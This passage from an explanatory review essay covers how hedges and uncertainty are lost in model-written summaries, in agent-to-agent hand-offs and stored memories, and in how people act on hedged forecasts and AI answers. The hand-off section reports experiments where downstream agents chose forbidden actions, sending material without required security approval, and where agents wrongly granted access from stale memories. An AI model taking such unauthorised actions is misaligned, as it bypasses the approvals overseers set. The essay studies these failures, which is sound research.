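| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 4% |

Some of the shifts are mild. Changing "declined" to "declines" counts as a broader claim, although many readers would hardly notice the difference.

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with experts who had summarized the same articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds that a summary had a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but a ratio of odds overstates the difference in likelihood when an outcome is common. If half of the experts' summaries had been broad, 83% of the models' summaries would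 have been, which is about 1.7 times the experts' share. The experts were also a demanding comparison, since they were specialists writing for specialists and had less reason to exaggerate than university press offices do.

Dropping a limit on scope, like dropping a hedge, leaves the reader with a stronger claim than the evidence supports. But a hedge shows how sure the writer is of a claim, and the scope is what the claim covers. A model can therefore drop a limit on scope without dropping a hedge. Llama 3.3 did this when it summarized a study of patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis. The study found that those who took aspirin had more symptomatic blood clots within 90 days than those who took enoxaparin. In Llama's summary, the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations. The summary added a hedge,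 "suggests", but left out both the 90 days and the osteoarthritis. In the X-ray example, by contrast, only the certainty changed, because "could be" and "are present" refer to the same patient and the same scan.

Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the overbroad summaries contained words such as "may" and "suggests". Counting hedges would therefore miss many of these summaries.

### Models from 2026

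No one seems to have directly repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test on models from 2026, but Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) did a similar study in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They examined seven systems that search for sources and write reports with citations. From each report, they extracted the main conclusions, collected evidence for and against them from the cited documents, and had a language model rate how far each conclusion went beyond that evidence. A score of 1 means the conclusion stayed within the evidence, and a score of 3 or more means it was overstated enough to mislead.

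On the largest of four sets of questions, 27% of the conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, because a human annotator who checked a sample agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more. Newer systems still overstate conclusions, though this task is harder than summarizing one text, and the results don't show whether models have improved since 2025.

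*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested somewhat older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,200 clinical documents with 9,184 labelled expressions of certainty or doubt. The models wrote either a summary for the next clinician or a version for the patient. Without a specific instruction to preserve uncertainty, they kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five expressions into definite statements. These figures are approximate because the expressions were labelled automatically, and reviewers found 82% of a sample of the labels correct.

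### Why the hedges disappear

A model that shortens a text can save space by removing hedges without damaging the grammar. Belem and colleagues found that shortening explains only part of the increase in certainty. Shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty, but several models still raised it in about 45–55% of the news versions whose length was within one word of the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often replaced cautious verbs with stronger ones such as "discovered", which saves no space.

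Compression may also remove some kinds of hedges more than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost mainly conversational hedges, while formal ones held steady or increased slightly.

Models may also remove hedges because they imitate science journalism, which often does so. Human-written news versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals in 24% of cases, compared with 44–75% for the models' versions. The comparison is rough because the journalists had different information and aims. Imitating news also can't explain the changes in X-ray reports. Belem and colleagues also checked whether models strengthen claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful correlation.

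Researchers most often suggest that models remove hedges because of training on human preferences, in which a model learns to produce the kind of answers people rate highly. If raters prefer confident answers, models may learn to avoid hedges. Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues in which models answering questions began to favour expressions of certainty after this kind of training. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues asked people and models to choose the best wording for a moderately strong result. ChatGPT-5 chose the unhedged "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. DeepSeek, like most people, preferred "This study suggests". But it was among the worst models in the 2025 study of summaries, so the wording a model prefers may be a poor guide to how it summarizes.

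None of these studies tested whether preference training causes models to remove hedges when they rewrite. Researchers could test this by having one model rewrite the same texts before and after preference training. The explanation would also have to account for GPT-5.4, which mostly lowered certainty in the news task, and for the chains that toned down overconfident texts.

Researchers have tested the effect of prompt wording more thoroughly. Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although it made Claude 3.5 Sonnet less likely to draw one. They speculate that mentioning inaccuracy makes models more likely to produce it, but they did not test this.

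For the scientific sentences, Belem and colleagues added instructions to their prompts to preserve the meaning, invent nothing, and keep the same degree of certainty. Together, these reduced the share of outputs with altered certainty from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news versions. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases about equally common, so the average certainty was roughly right. That doesn't help someone reading a single X-ray report, because about 40% of individual sentences were still more or less certain than their sources.

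When the models' output was set to be least random, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower in Peters and Chin-Yee's summaries, but changes in certainty were more common in Belem and colleagues' rewrites. A setting that helps preserve a claim's scope may therefore not help preserve its hedges.

An instruction to keep hedges can't work if the hedges aren't in the model's input. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which can easily leave out a study's limitations. The researchers had both models write their reports again with the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match each claim to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

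| | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

Each change reduced the overstatement somewhat, and combining them more than halved it. The reports also became 1.3 to 1.4 times as long.

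## Language-model agents that pass on an answer without its uncertainty

When a language model rewrites a text, a hedge may survive, because the result is still prose. But agents often pass on something much shorter, such as a year, a search query or an airport code, which leaves no room for a hedge.

In a typical agent system, an orchestrator splits a request into subtasks and gives each one to a subagent. The subagent searches the web, reads files or runs programs and then reports back, and the orchestrator assembles the final answer. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested a common version of this arrangement, in which each subagent saw only its instruction and the orchestrator saw only the subagent's final answer, not the searches behind it. This design is useful because search results can run to many pages, and models become slower and less accurate as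 their input grows.

Agents don't seem to discuss uncertainty much. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, analysed 41,330 exchanges in which three agents worked together on mathematics, general knowledge or programming questions. They sorted the content into answers, reasoning, verification, references to another agent's work, and statements that an answer had not changed. Most messages contained reasoning, an answer or both. Verification appeared in 30–44% of messages when the agents debated one another, but in about 1% or less when they took turns without assigned roles. Uncertainty did not emerge as a category, though the agents may still have expressed some, since a hedged answer would have counted as an answer.

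### Two decisions that look the same

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to a program. Suppose a user asks a travel agent built on a language model for a flight to "San Jose". The model puts a 51% probability on San José in Costa Rica and 49% on San Jose in California. The booking program needs an airport code, so the model sends `book_flight(destination="SJO")`, the code for Costa Rica. If another user makes the same request but mentions wanting to see the rainforest, the probability of Costa Rica rises to 99%, but the model sends the same call.

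Suppose a wrong booking costs $300 and asking the user a question causes annoyance equivalent to a $5 loss. Booking without asking then has an expected cost of 0.49 × 300 = $147 for the first user and 0.01 × 300 = $3 for the second, so the system should ask the first user and book for the second. A program that receives only "SJO" can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to ask both users or neither.

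Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generalize this argument in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. Before an agent chooses an output, it has a probability distribution over the possible ones, but the interface accepts only one output, so many different distributions lead to the same one. In their example, an agent that gives three search queries probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% sends the same query as an agent that gives them 36%, 34% and 30%. A downstream component can still estimate how risky the query is, but an estimate based on the query alone must be the same in both cases.

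Shi and colleagues call the result confidence laundering. One component outputs an uncertain choice as a valid query or a correctly formatted field, and the next component treats the content as reliable because the format is valid.

The argument is correct, but it covers only what a downstream component can infer from the output alone. The component often has the user's question as well, and may detect that "San Jose" is ambiguous. It could also run the upstream model several times to see whether the choice changes.

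A near-tie can also be harmless. If the three search queries are different wordings of the same request, a 36–34–30 split does not affect the quality of the results. The 49% matters in the travel example because the alternatives are in different countries. The 51% is worth sending only if it is reasonably well calibrated, unlike the confidence of the coding agents discussed earlier.

The travel agent could also avoid the problem by asking the user before it makes the call, while it still has both alternatives. Losing the uncertainty at the hand-off does harm only when a later component has to decide whether to check.

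### A guess that came back as an answer

In one of Stojanovska and colleagues' examples, uncertainty was lost both in the orchestrator's instruction to a subagent and in the subagent's reply. The request was for the release years of several titles, without any mention that they were books. One was *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett that was too recent to be in the training data of the model, GPT-5. The orchestrator told the subagent to find the year of the most notable film or short film with that title. The 2026 book appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913. Its reply didn't mark the year as a guess, and the orchestrator used it as its final answer.

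"Film" was the orchestrator's own assumption, and GPT-5 often made such assumptions. When it had to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for books published after its training data ended. A subagent that sees only the instruction can't tell whether the title belongs to an older book or a new one. When GPT-5 searched for new books itself, it was right in 63% of the searches where it specified the kind of work.

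Across four models from 2025, a single agent and an orchestrator that had to delegate both answered 77% of items about older facts correctly, on average. For newer facts, the single agent averaged 75% and the orchestrator 66%. The effect varied widely between models. On recent economic growth rates, GPT-5 scored 89% alone and 35% when it had to delegate, while the smallest model, Qwen3-30B, did better with compulsory delegation in six of eight comparisons.

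Subagents also failed to mention problems with their searches. When a website refused access to a page, single agents still answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% for systems that had to delegate and 52% for systems that could choose whether to delegate. These gaps of about 20 points are much larger than the overall gaps of about 5 and 7 points, as one would expect if the orchestrator couldn't work around failures it didn't know about.

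However, the affected items differed between systems, and those in the delegating systems may have been harder. Stojanovska and colleagues also instructed subagents to report failed searches, but the gains were limited. Either missing reports were not the main problem, or the orchestrators made little use of the reports they received.

Without a confidence estimate, an orchestrator also has little basis for deciding which answers to check. The orchestrators in the study repeated a task about as often when the answer was right as when it was wrong. They sent out the same task again after 6.6% of all replies about older facts and 8.6% of those about newer ones. For correct replies, the rates were 6.4% and 8.8%.

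The orchestrators were better at choosing which answers to dispute. They challenged about 3% of all replies but no more than 0.3% of the correct ones. In one of those correct replies, a subagent dated the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but the orchestrator recalled the year as 2022 and so decided that the subagent was wrong.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) tested how well an orchestrator performs without some of the information its subagents normally send. A subagent sends three things: a summary of its progress, uncertainty and obstacles; a request for a change of plan; and the evidence behind the request. Removing any of the three lowered the success rate on GAIA2, a benchmark for AI assistants. Removing the evidence lowered it the most, which suggests that an orchestrator benefits more from seeing what a subagent found than from reading the subagent's summary. The test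 can't isolate the value of reporting uncertainty, because removing the summary also removed the information on progress and obstacles.

### Sure of what it was told

*Lost in Communication* (2026) uses the term "vanishing uncertainty" for the weakening of an uncertainty signal between two agents. In its experiment, an orchestrator relayed a subagent's reply, and the researchers measured both agents' uncertainty in four standard ways. They tested three open-weight models on recalling facts, estimating quantities and using tools. The orchestrator's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the subagent's, even when the relayed content was held fixed. A developer who monitors only the orchestrator could therefore miss that the subagent had been guessing.

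It is less clear that the orchestrator is making a mistake. Uncertainty measures typically look at how a model spreads probability over possible words, or at how much its answers vary across repeated runs. Suppose a subagent replies "1913" and the orchestrator's job is to pass that on. The orchestrator should write "1913" on every run, because there is no doubt about what the subagent said, even if the subagent is wrong.

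The orchestrator's low uncertainty is misleading only if someone reads it as confidence in the answer. It covers only the orchestrator's own step, just as the 90% reported by the last stage of the three-stage pipeline covers only that stage.

If the subagent's reply gives no hint of doubt, the correlation should be weak by Shi and colleagues' argument, because the orchestrator can't recover doubt from a reply that doesn't express it. Any remaining correlation may arise because the same questions are difficult for both agents. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the measures than about the orchestrator's judgement. *Lost in Communication* similarly concludes that standard measures don't expose risks that originate outside the agent being measured.

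An orchestrator that is supposed to answer the question, not just relay a reply, has reason to treat the reply as uncertain when it conflicts with the orchestrator's other information or comes without evidence. The test described earlier, which varies only the stated confidence, would show whether the orchestrator acts on that uncertainty.

### Sending the doubt along with the answer

Shi and colleagues propose that the upstream model send some of its hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes while generating text, along with its answer. These may contain traces of alternatives that do not appear in the text. The researchers call these traces "latent uncertainty" and argue that a confidence score or a written explanation can lose too much of them.

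The researchers tested this with Qwen-1.5B, a very small language model (1.5 billion parameters). The model used web search to answer questions from the HotpotQA dataset, which require facts from several sources. It answered each question 20 times, and the researchers grouped the answers by meaning. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Dividing by log 20 gives a scale from 0, when all 20 answers agree, to 1, when they all differ. The researchers used this entropy to label each question as high or low uncertainty, and a downstream predictor had to recover the label from what it received.

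| What the predictor received | Ranking score | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a confidence score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The ranking score (AUROC) is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen high-uncertainty case above a randomly chosen low-uncertainty one, so guessing would give 0.5. With the answer alone, the predictor did only slightly better than guessing, which supports the argument about interfaces.

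The percentages in the last column are less impressive than they look. In the appendix, the model was highly uncertain on 77–82% of questions, depending on their difficulty. If the same labels were used here, always guessing "high uncertainty" would have been right about 79% of the time. That is more accurate than the predictor was with the answer alone or with the confidence score, and about as accurate as it was with the written description.

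The hidden states also had an advantage, because Shi and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, to predict the same kind of label that they then used to judge it. They tested it on different questions, so it could not simply memorise the answers.

The comparison also does not show that a single number is too little to send, because the label itself comes from a single number, the entropy. If the upstream agent had sent the entropy, the predictor could have recovered the label almost perfectly, so the confidence score in the test must have been less informative than the entropy. Using hidden states may still require less computation, because reading them takes one run of the model and computing the entropy takes 20.

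The labels don't capture the near-tie that motivates the argument either. Under the appendix's definition, a question is highly uncertain only if its entropy is at least 0.5 and no group contains more than half of the answers. If 10 of the 20 answers are Costa Rica and 10 are California, the entropy is log 2 / log 20, or 0.23, so the question doesn't qualify. An equal split among four different answers gives only 0.46.

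These results come from one small model and one dataset, and the predictor only had to recognise uncertainty, not act on it. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times would count as certain, so recognising uncertainty would not catch that error. Sending hidden states also requires access to a model's internals and a receiver that can interpret those states, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Their chart shows an uncertainty signal reducing overconfidence in several downstream models, but they don't explain how they measured this.

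### Firm stops that turn into caveats

A hand-off between agents can report a problem without making clear that it must be resolved before the next step. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, describe an agent that has to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline. A reviewing agent finds that the summary needs approval from a security review and that the approval is missing. The hand-off describes the approval as a formality that should not delay the summary. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

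All the agents recognise that approval is missing, so they are not uncertain about the facts, but the rule that nothing may be sent without approval has weakened. The study is still useful for understanding lost uncertainty because it separates the hand-off from earlier mistakes, since the reviewer had correctly identified the obstacle in all 1,296 runs.

One model call reviewed the case with the full policy, another wrote the hand-off, and a third chose an action without seeing the policy. In the control runs, the hand-off contained the reviewer's finding unchanged. In the other runs, it summarized the finding or placed it in a new context. Each comparison used the same tasks and models, and the permissions never changed.

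| What the hand-off did | Stop weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on the finding unchanged (controls) | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened it but kept the standard fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Cited a similar case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Put an existing plan first | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Shortened it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
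| Left the approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |

None of the 336 control runs contained a weakened stop or a forbidden action, so the change in the hand-off caused the failures in the other runs. The table doesn't show how often agents would weaken a stop on their own, though, because several conditions, such as repeating that the risk is low, come close to building in the failure.

A separate comparison of summaries, with 48 runs for each type, comes closer to ordinary use. A light summary weakened the stop in 25% of runs but never led to a forbidden action. A normal two-step hand-off weakened it in every run and led to a forbidden action in 54%. Hand-offs with three or four steps led to a forbidden action in about 80% of runs. These longer hand-offs also suggested that everyone agreed on delivery, so the number of steps may not be the only cause.

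The rate of forbidden actions also depended heavily on the last agent's instructions. Sun and colleagues told it to treat the hand-off as authoritative, stop at an explicit blocker and treat caveats as non-blocking, so an agent that went ahead after reading a caveat was following instructions.

They then took 64 hand-offs, most of them damaged, and ran each one twice. Without any repair, the agent chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Restoring the full description of the obstacle reduced the rate to zero. Telling the agent to check for authorization, without repairing the hand-offs, reduced it to 1.6%.

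An authorization check is thus nearly as effective as repairing the record for the immediate decision, but it leaves the damaged record in place for any later agent that uses it. Repairing the record also helps agents that haven't been told to check for authorization. In a related test with newly written hand-offs, adding only a "stop" label cut forbidden actions from 81% to zero, while adding only the missing requirement left them at 73%. This is roughly what one would expect from the instructions, but it also shows that a simple label can be enough to preserve the force of a finding.

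The models differed widely. Averaged over all conditions, including the controls, DeepSeek V4 Pro weakened the stop in 65–70% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 43–58%, depending on whether it reasoned at length first. GPT-5.4 mini weakened the stop in 23% of runs and never chose a forbidden action.

### Errors that become harder to find

If a hand-off loses the original doubt, a later agent may still notice that something is wrong. *The Hallucination Snowball* measured how likely this is at each stage of its chain of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer. The study altered 346 figures that the first model had taken from company accounts, and did not mark them as uncertain. GPT-4o then looked for suspicious claims in the text from each stage, without access to the accounts.

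GPT-4o flagged 72% of the altered figures in the first text, 60% in the analysis, 53% in the written report and 51% after the review. In the study's example, a false cost of $71.2 billion leads to a false growth rate in the analysis, which is then attributed to supply-chain problems in the report. The original error becomes harder to find because a reader would have to undo both the explanation and the calculation.

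Some of the decline may have a harmless cause. In the run without checks mentioned earlier, which used a different model, only 61% of the altered figures survived, and a checker can't flag a figure that is no longer there. (Conclusions based on it may remain, however.)

When the researchers checked the figures against reference values after every stage, only 16% of the altered figures reached the final report, compared with 58% when they checked only at the end. The early checks had two advantages in this comparison. The figures were easier to match before later models had reworked them, and the early checks could pass corrections to the next model, whereas the final check could only flag errors.

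The study also estimates that 89% of errors escape at the last hand-off, but that percentage seems to include errors that an earlier check had already removed. Only about a quarter of the altered figures were still present at the last hand-off. The last check caught 10.7% of the original total, which could be more than 40% of those that remained.

### Evidence from products in use

The closest evidence from deployed systems concerns memory. Some commercial products store what agents learn across sessions by using a language model to turn conversations into lists of facts. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two of these products, mem0 and LangMem, with invented conversations. Early on, someone mentions that a colleague, Alice, is an administrator. She later loses that status in a conversation that is never given to the products.

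Both mem0 and LangMem stored a statement that Alice had been promoted to administrator, with nothing to show that it might be out of date. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then decided on requests for access, and wrongly granted 11 of 16 with mem0's memory and 12 of 16 with LangMem's. It wrongly granted none when the conversation itself included the correction.

The original remark was true when someone made it, so the main loss was its age and origin, not a stated probability. Kwon also tested the effect of wording directly, without a memory product. When the agent read "Alice's clearance is admin", all five models wrongly granted 81% of requests. When it read that Alice was "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models granted none, and the other three granted 24–40%. All five models granted fewer requests when they saw the hedge, so losing it in storage can change the outcome.

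Labeling a stored value as unverified was less dependable than hedging in the sentence itself. The label cut Claude Sonnet's wrong grants from 77% to 18%, but made no difference to GPT-4o mini or Qwen 2.5. Keeping the original conversation word for word preserved its tentative phrasing. Giving the agent a reliable staff directory as well as its memory eliminated the wrong grants in all three models Kwon tested.

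Kwon chose this task to make the agent's reliance on its memory visible, not because it is typical. A company would be unwise to grant access based on a remembered conversation. Sun and colleagues repeated part of their experiment in AutoGen and LangGraph, two toolkits for building agent systems. The hand-offs weakened firm stops there too, but each toolkit had only eight runs per condition, and the tasks were still synthetic.

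No published study seems to have measured how often agents in everyday use drop the uncertainty when they pass on an answer, or how often this leads to a wrong action. Companies that run such agents may already have the logs needed to do so. They could find cases in which a subagent expressed doubt but the final answer left it out, then check how many of those answers were wrong.

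## People who are shown a hedge or a range and act on the single answer

The last hand-off in a chain is often to a person. Sometimes a model has removed the hedges before that person sees the output, or the person isn't paying attention, like the operator in Tempe. But people can also read a hedge or a range and still act on the single best guess.

### Hurricane Charley

On 13 August 2004, Hurricane Charley struck Punta Gorda, on Florida's south-west coast, with winds of 145 mph. For more than a day, the official forecast map had shown a thin black line running to Tampa Bay, about 70 miles further north. Punta Gorda was well inside the white cone that the map showed around the line.

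The National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official US forecasts, introduced this map in 2002. *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) explains that forecasters drew a circle around each predicted position of the storm's centre, with a radius equal to the average forecast error of the previous ten years, and joined the circles into a cone. The centre stayed inside the cone about two thirds of the time, close to the 68% for an Android phone's accuracy circle. The cone was the same width for every storm in a given year, so it didn't show whether a particular storm was unusually hard to predict.

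| Time | Official forecast |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, 11 pm | Hurricane watch covers most of Florida's west coast |
| Thursday, 5 am | Line runs over Tampa Bay |
| Thursday, 5 pm | Hurricane warning extends from the lower Florida Keys to north of Tampa Bay |
| Friday, 5 am | Chance of a strike around Charlotte Harbor is 50%; line still runs over Tampa Bay |
| Friday, 2 pm | Line moves to Charlotte County |
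| Friday, about 3:45 pm | Charley strikes Punta Gorda |

Anyone in Punta Gorda who waited until the forecast line pointed to the city had less than two hours to leave. The 50% figure comes from Max Mayfield, then the NHC's director, who said of the area's residents, "They were in the cone of uncertainty for four days." At even odds, leaving is the better choice for anyone who thinks being caught in a hurricane is worse than a needless trip. The stated uncertainty was therefore reasonably accurate, and using it would have changed what many people did.

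A survey by several government agencies suggests that many people relied on the line when deciding whether to evacuate. In the zones at risk from even the weakest hurricanes, 53% of residents around Tampa Bay evacuated, compared with 31% on the south-west coast. About half of the south-west residents who stayed said they would have left if Charley had seemed to be heading straight for them.

That last answer probably overstates the line's influence. If half of the 69% who stayed had left, about 65% would have evacuated. Around Tampa Bay, where the line did point at the residents, 53% evacuated. Broad and colleagues make no causal claim, because evacuation also depends on official orders, housing, transport and previous experience of hurricanes. Some television stations had removed the line from their maps, so comparing their viewers with those of other stations would have been a better test,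 but the survey didn't record which version people had seen.

The NHC's forecasters also avoid moving the forecast track line sharply from one forecast to the next, because a line that swings back and forth gives conflicting information to the authorities who order evacuations. This can make the best guess look steadier than it is. Two local television meteorologists told viewers that Hurricane Charley seemed to be turning several hours before the NHC mentioned it.

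### Redrawing the map

After the 2004 season, the National Weather Service asked the public to choose between three versions of the map. Of 962 people who replied, 540 preferred the original, 201 chose coloured circles without a line, and 121 chose the original's dots without the connecting line. The vote was a poor test because it was open to anyone online and measured what people liked, not what they understood. One person who saw the dots said they had "mentally connected" them and imagined a track. Others thought the new versions showed a larger cone, though the cone was the same size in all three.

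The NHC now offers the map with and without the line. According to Skeptical Science, a website about climate science, many versions still included the line during Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in 2022. Removing the line also doesn't correct another misreading. The cone shows only where the storm's centre may go, but the *Final Literature Review Summary Report*, a review of research on the cone, notes that in 2016 many people, including partners of the National Weather Service, still took it for the area the storm would damage. Someone who makes this mistake may use the whole cone and still feel safe in a house just outside it.

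### "I'm not sure, but…"

Researchers studying hurricane maps can only guess why people stayed, but in an experiment they can show some readers an answer with a hedge and others the same answer without one. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people in the US. Participants could search the internet while answering eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer from memory.

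Three groups also saw answers from "AI System A", a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken its eight answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four were wrong. One group saw no hedges. For each of the other two groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

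| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No access to the system | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The people without access had not seen the system's answers, so their 58.4% is how often they reached the same answer on their own.

The first-person group agreed with the system significantly less often than the group that saw no hedges, and gave more correct answers. The impersonal group differed in the same direction, but those differences could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects, but the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, impersonal hedges lowered agreement more (from 85% on unhedged answers to 71% on hedged ones) than first-person hedges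 did (from 80% to 73%). Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a design guide that draws on the study, presents first-person hedges as a way to reduce overreliance but advises designers to test them, because such measures can backfire.

The next table separates the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

| Hedge | Right answers followed: unhedged | Right answers followed: hedged | Wrong answers followed: unhedged | Wrong answers followed: hedged |
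|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

People followed about half of the system's wrong answers even when it had said it was unsure. Some of these people would have been wrong anyway, since people without the system got the same questions wrong 35% of the time. People who used the system but saw no hedges got them wrong 67% of the time. Compared with the 35% baseline, a first-person hedge removed about 60% of the extra errors that the wrong answers caused.

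But the hedges were random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. They improved readers' accuracy because the system was wrong half the time, so readers did better by trusting it less, whichever answers they doubted. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, a first-person hedge would lower readers' accuracy once the system was right more than about 74% of the time, and an impersonal hedge would do so above about 57%. These thresholds are rough because the estimates behind them have wide margins of error.

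### What readers can tell from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used hedges that carried information. They measured a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. They then showed 301 people the model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

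Given one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 assigned the higher probability to the right one about 75% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 78% of the time. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59–60% on the same measure, where guessing would give 50%. Readers therefore did not get most of the information about errors that the models' probabilities contained.

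Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The experiment may have exaggerated this, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of its set correctly, so readers who expected its usual performance would have been too confident. This choice of questions doesn't explain why readers had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

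In a further experiment, the models wrote that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in explanations of different lengths. Readers' confidence rose and fell with the wording, as it should. It also rose with length, although the extra text didn't help them recognize errors. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and the hedge, a difference that could be due to chance.

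The researchers then kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Among these, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across these experiments, readers gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

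A hedge can improve a decision only if the reader has a way to check the answer or a better alternative, so unchanged decisions are not by themselves evidence that readers ignored the hedge. Someone who can't work out a physics problem has nothing better to use than a doubtful answer. In Kim and colleagues' study, readers could search the internet, and they said they had done so 34% of the time when an answer carried a first-person hedge, compared with 23% for unhedged answers.

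### Readers who discount too much

Some readers react far more strongly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how the phrase introducing an answer affected how often people relied on it.

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
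| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase may have had only about 25 ratings. Chance could easily explain the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but not the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

This is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' study, in which people agreed with 73% of the answers that began with "I'm not sure", but the tasks were very different. Zhou and colleagues used a simulated trivia game without real model answers, while Kim and colleagues' readers saw a full explanation with links and had to answer yes or no. Steyvers and colleagues' result on length suggests that a long explanation can partly offset the effect of a hedge at the start.

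Relying on almost no hedged answers is sometimes reasonable. If readers can look up the answer in ten seconds, they should probably do so even when hedged answers are right half the time. When they can't look it up, rejecting the hedged answer can make things worse, as it did for the people who overruled the models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

Hedges also hurt the company that adds them. People who saw first-person hedges in Kim and colleagues' system were less inclined to use it again, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. One person who saw the hedges complained that the system was "very non-committal".

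### Doctors

Doctors might use uncertainty better than Steyvers and colleagues' participants did, because they have the knowledge those participants lacked. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified images of blood cells with the help of a model that showed an uncertainty score. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. But the researchers had deliberately included wrong predictions with low uncertainty scores, which an expert who trusted the scores would have accepted. Some of the 12 errors may therefore have come from using the uncertainty rather than ignoring it.

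There is more evidence on how doctors treat AI advice in general, and the results vary widely. In an online experiment in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who started with a wrong answer adopted correct advice only 10% of the time. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians did so 64% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83% after they saw a language model's answer and its sources.

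The physicians in that study also judged whether the sources supported the model's answer. When a majority judged that at least one source did, the model was right on 93% of questions, compared with 66% otherwise. But apparent support also made wrong answers more persuasive. Physicians who had started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the model kept their own in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when a source did.

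These cases are few, and physicians who found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, the result suggests a problem for hedges in real products, where a hedged answer may also cite three apparently relevant papers, a combination that Chanda and colleagues did not test.

### Poor presentation or stubborn overreliance?

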